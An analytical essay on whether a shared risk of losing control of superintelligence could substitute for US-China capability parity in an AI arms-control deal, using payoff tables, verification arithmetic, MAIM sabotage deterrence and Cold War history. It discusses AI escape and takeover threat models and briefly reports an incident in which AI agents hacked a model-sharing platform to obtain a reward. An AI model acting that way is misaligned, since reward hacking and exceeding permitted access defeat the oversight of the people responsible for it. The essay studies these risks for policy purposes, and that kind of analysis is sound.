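# Can a shared danger of losing control of AI stand in for equal capability in a great-power agreement?

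## Parity, mutual vulnerability and loss of control

Rival states have mostly agreed to limit, inspect or give up weapons when they were roughly equal in strength, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in the later Cold War. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in arms control, but the United States is ahead of China and means to stay ahead. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a line of communication on serious AI incidents. Some writers think they could go much further. They argue that an AI system that escaped human control would threaten the leading country as much as the one behind, and that this shared danger could replace equal strength as the basis for an agreement.

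Most of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

### Why negotiators have wanted parity

Capability parity is rough equality between two states in the strength that matters, which was missiles and warheads in nuclear negotiations and is advanced AI here. Parity makes an agreement easier to negotiate. Suppose one state has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 400. A freeze holds the rival at two-fifths of the leader's strength for as long as the treaty lasts. If each side scraps 200, the leader's advantage grows from 2.5:1 to 4:1. Halving both arsenals preserves the ratio the rival objects to, and a common ceiling of 400 requires the leader to give up 600 missiles and the rival none. If both states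 had 1,000, all four formulas would leave them level, and they could negotiate how deeply to cut without also arguing about which side would be left weaker.

Parity also makes an agreement easier to defend at home. A government can tell its generals and its legislature that its rival accepted the same limits and that the agreement has not locked it into an inferior position.

AI is harder to put into such a formula, since nobody can count it the way inspectors count silos. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, but they expect arms control over AI in general to fail because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems look nearly identical. They have more hope for a ban on superintelligence alone. Such a ban has a kind of parity built in, since neither state has superintelligence. But a state that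 believes it is a year away from building it gives up more by stopping than a state that believes it is two years away.

### How far apart the United States and China are

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on what is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark scores into one index of general capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, in data whose latest models date from December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI gives an average gap of four months, but between open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and closed ones, which is only a rough stand-in for China against the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites another Epoch estimate of six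 to seven months between the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying that result to other skills, or assuming that open models will soon match the jump that the best closed ones made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The two institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2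 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

Benchmark scores can make the same gap look tiny. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind in early October on LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. This could be consistent with a six-month lag, since several months of progress may add only a couple of points near the top of a test. Officials can therefore choose a measure that makes the gap look large or small.

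China's lag also depends on what American laboratories do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American ones closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models or reusing methods Americans have already proved. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. So China stays within months of the United States, despite having far less hardware, partly because American progress unintentionally helps it.

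Whether the US lead over China seems large or small depends partly on how nervous the observer is. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, estimated the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). He took this to mean that every month counted. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer.

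### Being vulnerable to each other, and being exposed together

Parity is easy to confuse with mutual vulnerability, in which each state can gravely harm the other whatever the other does. Mutual vulnerability is the usual explanation for why nuclear powers do not attack each other. A state that can still launch after a first strike can threaten to retaliate, and that threat deters even an attacker that would win the war. As Katzke and Futerman put it, the United States might prevail over China in an all-out war but still be unwilling to lose a major American city to win.

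The threat of nuclear retaliation requires enough weapons to survive a first strike. In a 1990 joint statement, Washington and Moscow agreed to favour systems that such a strike could not reliably destroy. Equal numbers matter much less, so two states can be mutually vulnerable without parity. Chinese strategists, whose country has a much smaller arsenal than America's, write of "asymmetric strategic stability", which rests on this kind of vulnerability.

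Under mutual vulnerability, the danger to each government comes from its rival. Each can hurt the other but refrains for fear of retaliation.

Shared exposure means that a single loss of control would harm both the leading and the trailing country, whoever caused it. The danger comes from the technology, not from retaliation. Chinese missiles can deter an American president but not an AI system that has escaped an American laboratory's control, and punishing the United States afterwards would not restore that control.

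To make its rival vulnerable, a weaker state must build missiles, hide them and convince the rival that they would work. It does not have to build anything to share the danger of losing control of AI, which is why the idea appeals to people who doubt that China will catch up, or would rather it did not. But a shared danger restrains only governments that believe in it, and this one is hard to prove. A missile test shows a rival what it faces, while nobody can demonstrate a superintelligence escaping, at the scale that would matter, without letting it happen.

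The two conditions can also conflict. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumption of racing advocates that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which must include the power to defeat another country's nuclear retaliation. On that assumption, a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would end mutual vulnerability, and the state that was behind would have good reason to fear it. One that did not obey would threaten its makers as well, since the same assumption implies that no military could defeat it.

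### Three fears that share a name

"AI risk" covers at least three fears, which officials often confuse. They are easiest to separate by asking who or what would cause the harm.

In a loss of control, the AI system itself does the harm. If the system is strong enough to overwhelm any army, both governments have reason to fear it. Smaller failures might harm only one country, which is a harder case. Fear of loss of control also includes fear of a rival's mistakes, such as an American's worry that a Chinese laboratory will cut corners and let a dangerous system loose.

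Misuse is when a person uses AI to cause harm, such as a criminal who wants a ransom or a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen. Both governments have such enemies, so they partly share the fear. But a government can live with criminals who attack only its rival, and the remedies burden the two countries unequally. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with software exploits and offensive cyber operations. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models and most leading American ones do not, so a rule against publishing would mainly affect China.

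Each government also fears that its rival will use AI against it, with the AI working as intended. This fear divides them, because whatever reassures one side alarms the other. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". An American audience would see these statements as reasons to hurry, but a planner in Beijing would find it hard to read them as anything but a threat.

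In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and criticised the overuse of national security arguments (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The call for safeguards concerns, on its face, a danger that China would share with the United States. The criticism is part of the dispute between the two states, at a time when Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Because the speech mixes these concerns, it offers less common ground than the call for human control would suggest on its own.

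### A price war and a wardrobe

Game theorists have two standard models for rivals who would both gain from restraint. They look alike and lead to opposite advice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road both do well if they both keep their prices up. But if one keeps its price up, the other can undercut it and take its customers, and if one cuts, the other has to cut too. So both cut, and both earn less than if neither had. A promise to keep prices up doesn't change this, because each station still gains by breaking it.

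In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. Suppose two housemates want to move a wardrobe upstairs on Saturday morning, which takes two people. Each would rather help than lie in, but only if the other gets up too. A promise is useful here because neither housemate gains by breaking it. The plan can fail only if one of them doubts that the other will get up.

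Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and they attach illustrative numbers to it. With the American payoff first, the numbers that fit their description are these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the two mixed outcomes, so that holding back would always be the better choice, but it is clear from their text that they mean the version above.) Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice once *p* passes one in nine, about 11 per cent. Their claim that inspectors would not need to catch everything rests on this calculation. Inspection works in this game by showing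 each side that the other is still holding back, without having to change what either side wants.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing becomes the better choice whatever China does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The two camps disagree largely about that one number, which people will set high if they expect the winner of a race to keep control of what it builds and low if they expect it to lose control. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma does not rest on loss of control alone. They also set the payoff low because they expect a race to raise the risk of war, and because they think even an obedient superintelligence could wreck American democracy by giving enormous power to whoever ran it.

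In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It counts Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. If it cares only about survival, it will build, because building carries a 10 per cent risk and not building a 20 per cent risk. Restraint would be the better choice only if Washington were more than 90 per cent sure that China was holding back, far above the earlier 11 per cent. Both countries in this example share a real fear of losing control, but the United States still builds because it fears China more.

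Whether shared exposure can replace parity therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a leading state that believed in the danger would accept limits alongside a rival too weak to force them on it. The second is whether the governments believe in the danger, or whether Washington and Beijing mostly mean threats from criminals and from each other when they talk about the risks of AI.

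## The case that a shared danger is enough

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the racing advocates' own assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They also grant that governments understand the stakes and put their own survival first. They do not try to prove that superintelligence is close or that it would be hard to control.

This kind of argument can persuade people who would dismiss most of what an AI safety campaigner told them, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects its starting assumption. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. A government with that more modest aim can ignore their argument without contradicting itself.

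### What a decisive advantage would imply

If no army could stop a superintelligence, losing control of one would be about as severe as a loss of control could be. Nuclear weapons don't pose this problem, since they need people to launch them. Much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act by itself, which would also let it escape its makers' control.

The assumption also makes a loss of control more likely. If the leading country's AI improved gradually, its rivals would see where things were heading and could copy the work, steal it, sabotage it or keep up with projects of their own, so no country could dominate the rest. The first builder would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI leapt ahead quickly, perhaps because AI systems had taken over the research that improves AI. But a sudden leap is also the worst case for control. Safety methods that worked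 on one generation might fail on a far more capable one, and engineers would have very little time to invent new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing people and money away from safety research.

The first half of this is hard to dispute, but the second half is weaker. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could pull away gradually, because its rivals would see defeat coming and intervene, but those rivals might be unable to prevent it. They also take no position on how likely a loss of control is. "More likely" could mean 30 per cent instead of 10, or 2 per cent instead of 1, and governments would treat those cases very differently.

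They think a race would probably also bring a risk of war, and they see only three ways to avoid war. China could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then China would not be racing and America would have no reason to. America could hide its project, but spies and satellites would notice the data centres, the power supply and the researchers' movements. Or China could think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and America would have no lead that it could use to work on safety.

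The danger of war comes from each side's ability to harm the other, not from a threat that both face together. The argument that a shared danger can replace equal strength therefore has to rest mainly on the risk of losing control of AI, and partly on the fear that an obedient superintelligence would give a few Americans unchecked power over the rest.

### How much trust restraint needs

The low threshold of one in nine comes from payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and only 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman add that their analysis would still hold if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. This is true, but the trust required rises steeply as that preference weakens.

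If mutual restraint is worth *R* instead of 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is better when the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than 1/(*R* − 1). With *R* at 3 the threshold is one in two, and with *R* at 2.5 it is two in three. At 2, where mutual restraint is worth no more than racing alone, nothing short of certainty is enough. The conclusion that two suspicious governments need only a little trust in each other therefore depends on the payoff of 10. For a reader who finds 3 more believable, they need much more.

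### Extinction also ends the state

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears raised a problem for realism, the theory that states care above all about their own survival. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote from his dissertation, he wrote that "there can be no states or nations without the continuation of humanity". A threat to humanity is therefore a threat to every state, and even a completely selfish government has to count extinction among the dangers to itself.

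Katzke and Futerman accept the observation but deny that governments will necessarily act on it, since a state that removes one threat to its survival may expose itself to a more likely one. In the earlier example, America builds because its own chance of losing control is 10 per cent, while the chance that China builds anyway is 20 per cent. A state that cares only about survival, and considers subjection to a rival as bad as extinction, should hold back when the chance that the rival will build superintelligence is lower than its own chance of losing control.

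Neither number is fixed. The 10 per cent is America's risk with the safety methods it already has. If rushing to win a race raised that risk to 25 per cent, it would exceed the 20 per cent and America would do better to hold back. The 20 per cent has to account for every other country or company that might build the AI, so it is harder to lower by negotiating with Beijing alone.

How bad each outcome would be matters as much as how likely it is. When the question was whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the bomb, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and do not rely on it, but a much milder version would change the result of their example. Suppose China, like America, would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of whatever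 it built. If America holds back, it then faces a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. If domination is half as bad as extinction, holding back is equivalent to an 11 per cent risk of extinction, which is worse than the 10 per cent risk from building, so America still builds. If domination is 40 per cent as bad, the total is a little over 9 per cent and America holds back. In this example, America holds back if its government thinks living under Chinese domination would be less than about 44 per cent as bad as everyone being dead.

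Sears was not optimistic that governments would think this way. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which covers attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014. He concluded that great powers fail to protect humanity when they fear "the Other" more than the existential threat. He listed the stability of the distribution of power among the factors that determine which fear is stronger, so in his account the balance between rivals still matters even when they face a common danger. The 10-and-20 example shows how a sensible, well-informed president could fully believe the warnings about extinction and still worry more about Beijing.

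### What inspectors can change

Inspection affects the chance that a rival builds superintelligence, but it doesn't make one's own superintelligence easier to control. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on each side being able to check what the other is doing. Take the 20 per cent as Washington's estimate of the chance that China would secretly break a ban, and suppose inspectors would catch a secret project 60 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. In 100 such situations, China cheats in 20, and the inspectors catch 12 of those and miss eight. That leaves 88 clean reports, of which eight, or about 9 per cent, are wrong. This is below America's own 10 per cent chance of losing control, so America should hold back after a clean report. If inspectors caught only half of all secret projects, about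 11 per cent of clean reports would be wrong, which is too many to justify holding back.

This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect, at least for a government that puts its own risk at 10 per cent. A government with more confidence in its engineers would need better inspectors. If Washington put its risk of losing control at only 2 per cent, the inspectors would have to catch about 92 per cent of secret projects. So the confidence of American laboratories affects what Washington would demand of inspections in China, even though the inspectors would never look at American safety work.

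States might also refuse to let the inspectors in. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. They also cite Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that this is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could meet both conditions, because nobody depends on it yet and building it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see. States could keep their military AI in separate buildings so that inspectors would not see military secrets. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could detect some of what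 satellites miss.

Katzke and Futerman are probably too hopeful about how easily inspectors could identify such a project. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a new system, and companies train their best commercial models in very large data centres too. Katzke and Futerman concede that identifying a project would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power. A ban that inspectors can check today could become impossible to check later, in which case it would only delay the danger.

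### One payoff at a time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They start with the game as racing advocates see it, a prisoner's dilemma, and then change one payoff at a time, giving their reasons for each change. These are the payoffs to one country, and the other country's are the same.

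| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing advocate's view** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| **After doubting the winner's dominance** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing is never worse, and better if the rival races |
| **After counting the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Holding back is better if the rival does too |

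The dangers behind the first change go well beyond a system that escapes its makers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list misuse by whoever controls AGI, wars to stop a rival from getting it, accumulated disruptions that societies cannot absorb, and a gradual handover of power to obedient machines, driven by companies' and countries' fear of falling behind. Making AI do what its designers intend would solve only the problem of escape. They also respond to the common claim that slowing AI development would slow safety research because researchers need the most advanced models to study. If a race doubles the pace, researchers get half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

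Yet all of this lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, and racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. A country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 1 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races. Even when the next change lowers the value of racing alone to 3, a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct in the strict sense that racing is no longer better in every case, but it still never does worse than holding back.

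The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they expect cooperation, and possibly deterrence, to limit the dangers. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival has a more than one-in-three chance of doing the same. They warn readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, so the one-in-three threshold is only illustrative.

They could have reached this result more directly. A country that raced alone could also lose control of what it built, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point when they argue that rapid progress would make it harder for any single nation to end up on top. If that risk lowered the payoff for racing alone to 2, while mutual restraint stayed at 3, the game would already be a trust dilemma with a threshold of one in two. It would be the game that Katzke and Futerman describe, with mutual restraint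 worth 3. The danger of losing control would then be enough without any extra benefits from cooperation, as long as it made winning a race worth less than not having one.

The two papers also disagree about what the winner of a race could do. Katzke and Futerman accept that the winner could dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it, because domination might require a lead of many generations of AI, not just one, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres long before the lead grows that large. Together, these views make a stronger argument against racing than either does alone, because the case for racing is weaker whichever is right. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the owner. If it wouldn't, there is less to win and less to fear from losing the race.

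This argument leaves out the possibility of an AI system strong enough to give one country a large and lasting military edge but weak enough that its makers could shut it down if it misbehaved. A government would then have a strong reason to race and much less reason to fear its own AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply to the government that races because it expects its rival to. They argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. In the earlier example, the 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence depends partly on what America does. If American restraint cut it to 8 per cent, America should hold back even if its own risk stayed the same. They leave open what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they think no country is ever in that position. They may be setting this case aside too quickly, because the same problem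 arises if a government thinks its own restraint would make little difference.

### The third risk of a race

In the October 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the argument to scholars of international relations. They point out that racing carries two old dangers, that the rival might win or that the race might start a war, and a new one, that the AI might escape human control and nobody would win. International relations theorists describe a world of states with no government above them, but an escaped superintelligence might become a power above them.

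They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, although officials would worry more once an AI system was visibly improving itself. If these doubts are justified, the case against racing depends even more on the danger of losing control.

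They explain that competition raises that risk because building AI without regard to safety is quicker than building it safely, so the least careful developer may well finish first. Cautious developers then have a reason to cut corners to stop a reckless one from winning. The same problem arises even if everyone means well, because laboratories will disagree about what is safe and the most optimistic one will go ahead, in effect deciding for everyone. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries. A treaty between two governments would not reach all of these, though few of them could afford to build the most advanced systems.

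Their evidence that AI might escape control is real but limited. They cite investigations of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043. But a system's breaking the rules of a test does not show that it could defeat every attempt to shut it down, and a system could seek power and be bad at getting it. The decision to race or hold back depends on the figure set at 10 per cent in the earlier example, and nobody has a well-founded estimate of it.

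Rendall and colleagues doubt that a ban would work in the long run, since better algorithms may eventually allow people to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more faith in safety research, because no state has an interest in its rival losing control. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States could similarly give China any method it found for keeping AI under control, without a treaty, inspectors or equal strength.

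Helping a rival control its AI is probably the easiest form of cooperation to defend, but the case for it depends on whether a government considers extinction worse than domination by that rival. If Washington considers them equally bad, it gains nothing by helping China control a superintelligence, and it might even lose if better control gave China the confidence to build one sooner. Only a government that considers extinction clearly worse has a strong reason to help. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

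### Do the payoffs assume the conclusion?

The payoffs in these games may have been chosen to favor restraint. Restraint is sensible if mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 2, but nobody has measured either value, and different numbers would support racing just as well.

Part of the answer is that the payoffs only record the conclusions of an earlier argument. Katzke and Futerman argue in their longest section, before they give any payoffs, that a lone racer would fare badly, and a critic has to find the mistake there. The racing advocate's table is no more neutral, because its payoff of 4 for racing alone assumes that the winner keeps control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at least make it easy to see where the two sides disagree, because a critic can accept one change to the table and reject the next.

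This answer works for the order of the payoffs, which determines whether two rivals could both be content to hold back, but not for their size, which determines how much trust they need and how good the inspectors must be. The claim that imperfect inspection would be enough depends on mutual restraint being far better than racing alone.

The order of preferences also depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that survival comes first. They infer from a "non-negligible" chance of disaster that both countries would prefer mutual restraint. That follows for a state that wants only to survive, because if nobody else is building superintelligence, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is a risk with no benefit to offset it. But real governments want other things as well, such as the faster growth and cures for disease that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say people expect from AGI. A government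 that wanted those badly enough might accept the 1 per cent risk and build, even if it were sure that its rival had stopped. The assumption is fair against an opponent who says that America must race in order to survive, but it is a weaker reply to one who simply wants to win.

Both papers also give the two countries identical payoffs, as if neither were ahead. But the leader gives up more by stopping, and the laggard has more to fear if the leader continues.

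## The case that agreement needs strength on both sides

Critics of the shared-danger argument point out that one country is ahead. Fear of losing control of AI might make both governments wish they could stop, but the critics doubt that either would sign an agreement unless each had some strength that the other wanted it to hold back.

### What each country would give up

Who loses from an agreement depends on its terms. Suppose China is seven months behind the United States, the average gap that Epoch AI found. If both countries froze their capabilities at current levels, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement held. If they agreed on a ceiling at the level American laboratories have already reached, the Americans would have to stop at once and China would catch up in about seven months. If both halved their pace, China would need 14 months to reach America's present level.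 China would have the most reason to object to the freeze, and the United States to the ceiling.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Distrust also makes a deal harder to reach. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

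American opponents of an agreement make almost the reverse complaint. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants limits on AI because it is behind. American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American law would back it, while the Chinese leadership would make sure that Chinese companies did not. A general slowdown would then affect only the United States and its allies.

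Both complaints can be right, because a country that is behind should dislike a freeze that both sides obey but welcome one that only its rival obeys. Dodge and Hochberg's argument therefore depends on China cheating without consequences. If inspectors could enforce a freeze, it would keep the United States ahead, so a government that cares about its lead should want one. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, says no one could enforce it. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

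A leader that paused alone could also end up worse off, even if no one cheated. Seth Center, who led the American delegation to the 2024 talks with China on AI, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Beijing may see American hesitation as an opening to push its commercial models worldwide.

### Waiting for equality

The simplest remedy is to wait until China catches up. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written a month before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, draws on nuclear history and compares China to the Soviet Union. It argues that the two governments cannot have a credible conversation about controlling AI until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Equality would answer both objections, because a freeze would no longer keep China in second place and the United States would have no lead to lose. Each country would also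 have a programme that the other wanted to limit.

Waiting for parity works better with missiles than with superintelligence. Warheads do not start a war by themselves, and the superpowers had time to become roughly equal before they agreed to limit their arsenals. But if the danger of losing control begins when the first superintelligence starts running, by the time a second country has one, both have already taken the risk they wanted to avoid. The countries would have to reach parity earlier, while their systems were still weak enough to control, and that parity might last only until the next American release.

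### Bargaining from a longer lead

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues instead for a larger American lead. McGuire, who ran policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, estimates that China is eight months behind. He thinks its priorities come from its fear of falling further behind, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology because it believes it can close the gap. He would tighten export controls to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to bargain for even modest limits on it, and would be more likely to keep its word because it would expect America's superior systems to catch it cheating.

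McGuire says the hacking power of AI models doubles every four months. If so, a country eight months behind trails by a factor of four, and a country 24 months behind by a factor of 64. These multiples shouldn't be taken literally, but they explain why he calls a two-year lead an eternity.

Salib also favours pressure. He argues that Beijing will not settle for second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to bring it to a mutual deal.

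These proposals explain why the laggard might sign better than they explain why the leader would. A United States two years ahead of a China with little to bargain with would have even less need to limit itself than it has now. McGuire's own example of a common interest is stopping a terrorist from using AI to make a biological weapon, but a government can guard against that without restraining its most advanced research. Washington would accept limits on that research only if it feared the research itself. The case for negotiating from strength therefore also depends on both sides being exposed to the danger of losing control, at least for an agreement about superintelligence.

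The evidence from Beijing is also ambiguous. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind, which is what McGuire would predict. Center also sees Chinese leaders speaking more openly about the risks, but he notes that China now has several capable models, which give it confidence. If that confidence makes Beijing willing to talk, widening the capability gap could end that willingness.

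It could also provoke an attack. China Books Review expects China's incentives for sabotage to grow the further behind it believes itself to be.

### The power to break the other side's machines

A weaker country may not need an AI system as good as its rival's if it can wreck the one its rival is building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this idea, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every state would expect this, so none would have much to gain by trying. Saboteurs might begin by hacking into a data centre and quietly spoiling the training of a new system. They could then attack the data centre's power supply and, at the extreme, bomb the site.

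In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states could carry out the threat. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Unlike a nuclear power threatening retaliation, a state relying on MAIM would act before its rival had finished its AI project, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

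The theory still requires strength on both sides, but a country could have good hackers and missiles without a good AI industry. This would suit China, and perhaps Russia, though Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country like Russia might choose outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work.

Their argument also covers loss of control, which they think could well happen during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human oversight. They say that even the racing country's allies would have reason to be gravely concerned. But they do not expect concern to be enough, because they think wary rivals would be unlikely to agree to stop voluntarily without a reliable way to detect and block violations.

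The best objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may do little to deter racing. Suppose sabotage works nine times out of ten. If it leaves a racer no worse off than stopping would have, racing is still worth a try, because the racer has one chance in ten of winning and otherwise loses nothing extra. To deter racing, sabotage must leave the racer worse off than stopping would have, by at least a ninth of the value of winning.

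Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face rivals willing to escalate. They also hope that threats aimed at recursion would push the racer towards less dangerous methods. Both replies are reasonable, though they describe slowing a race more than preventing one. Fear of losing control helps the theory here because it lowers the value of victory, so a weaker threat can deter.

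David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. No recursion has happened yet, so a government would be relying on a forecast for its security. The laggard's strength may also fade, because AI that is good at finding flaws in software can help the leader fix its own software. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could adopt an arrangement they could verify.

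### The Cold War record

People who doubt that shared fear is enough for an agreement usually cite the Cold War. The table uses the Federation of American Scientists' rounded estimates of all stockpiled warheads, including short-range ones.

| Year | Proposal or agreement | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1946** | Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | 9 | 0 | No agreement |
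| **1963** | Hotline and Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,000 | 4,200 | Both sides signed |
| **1964** | American offer to freeze missile and bomber numbers | 29,500 | 5,200 | Moscow refused |
| **1967** | Outer Space Treaty | 31,000 | 8,300 | Both sides signed |
| **1968** | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 29,500 | 9,400 | Both sides signed |
| **1971** | Agreement on nuclear accidents | 26,000 | 13,000 | Both sides signed |
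| **1972** | SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 26,500 | 14,500 | Both sides signed |
| **1972** | Biological Weapons Convention | 26,500 | 14,500 | Both sides signed, and Moscow secretly broke it |

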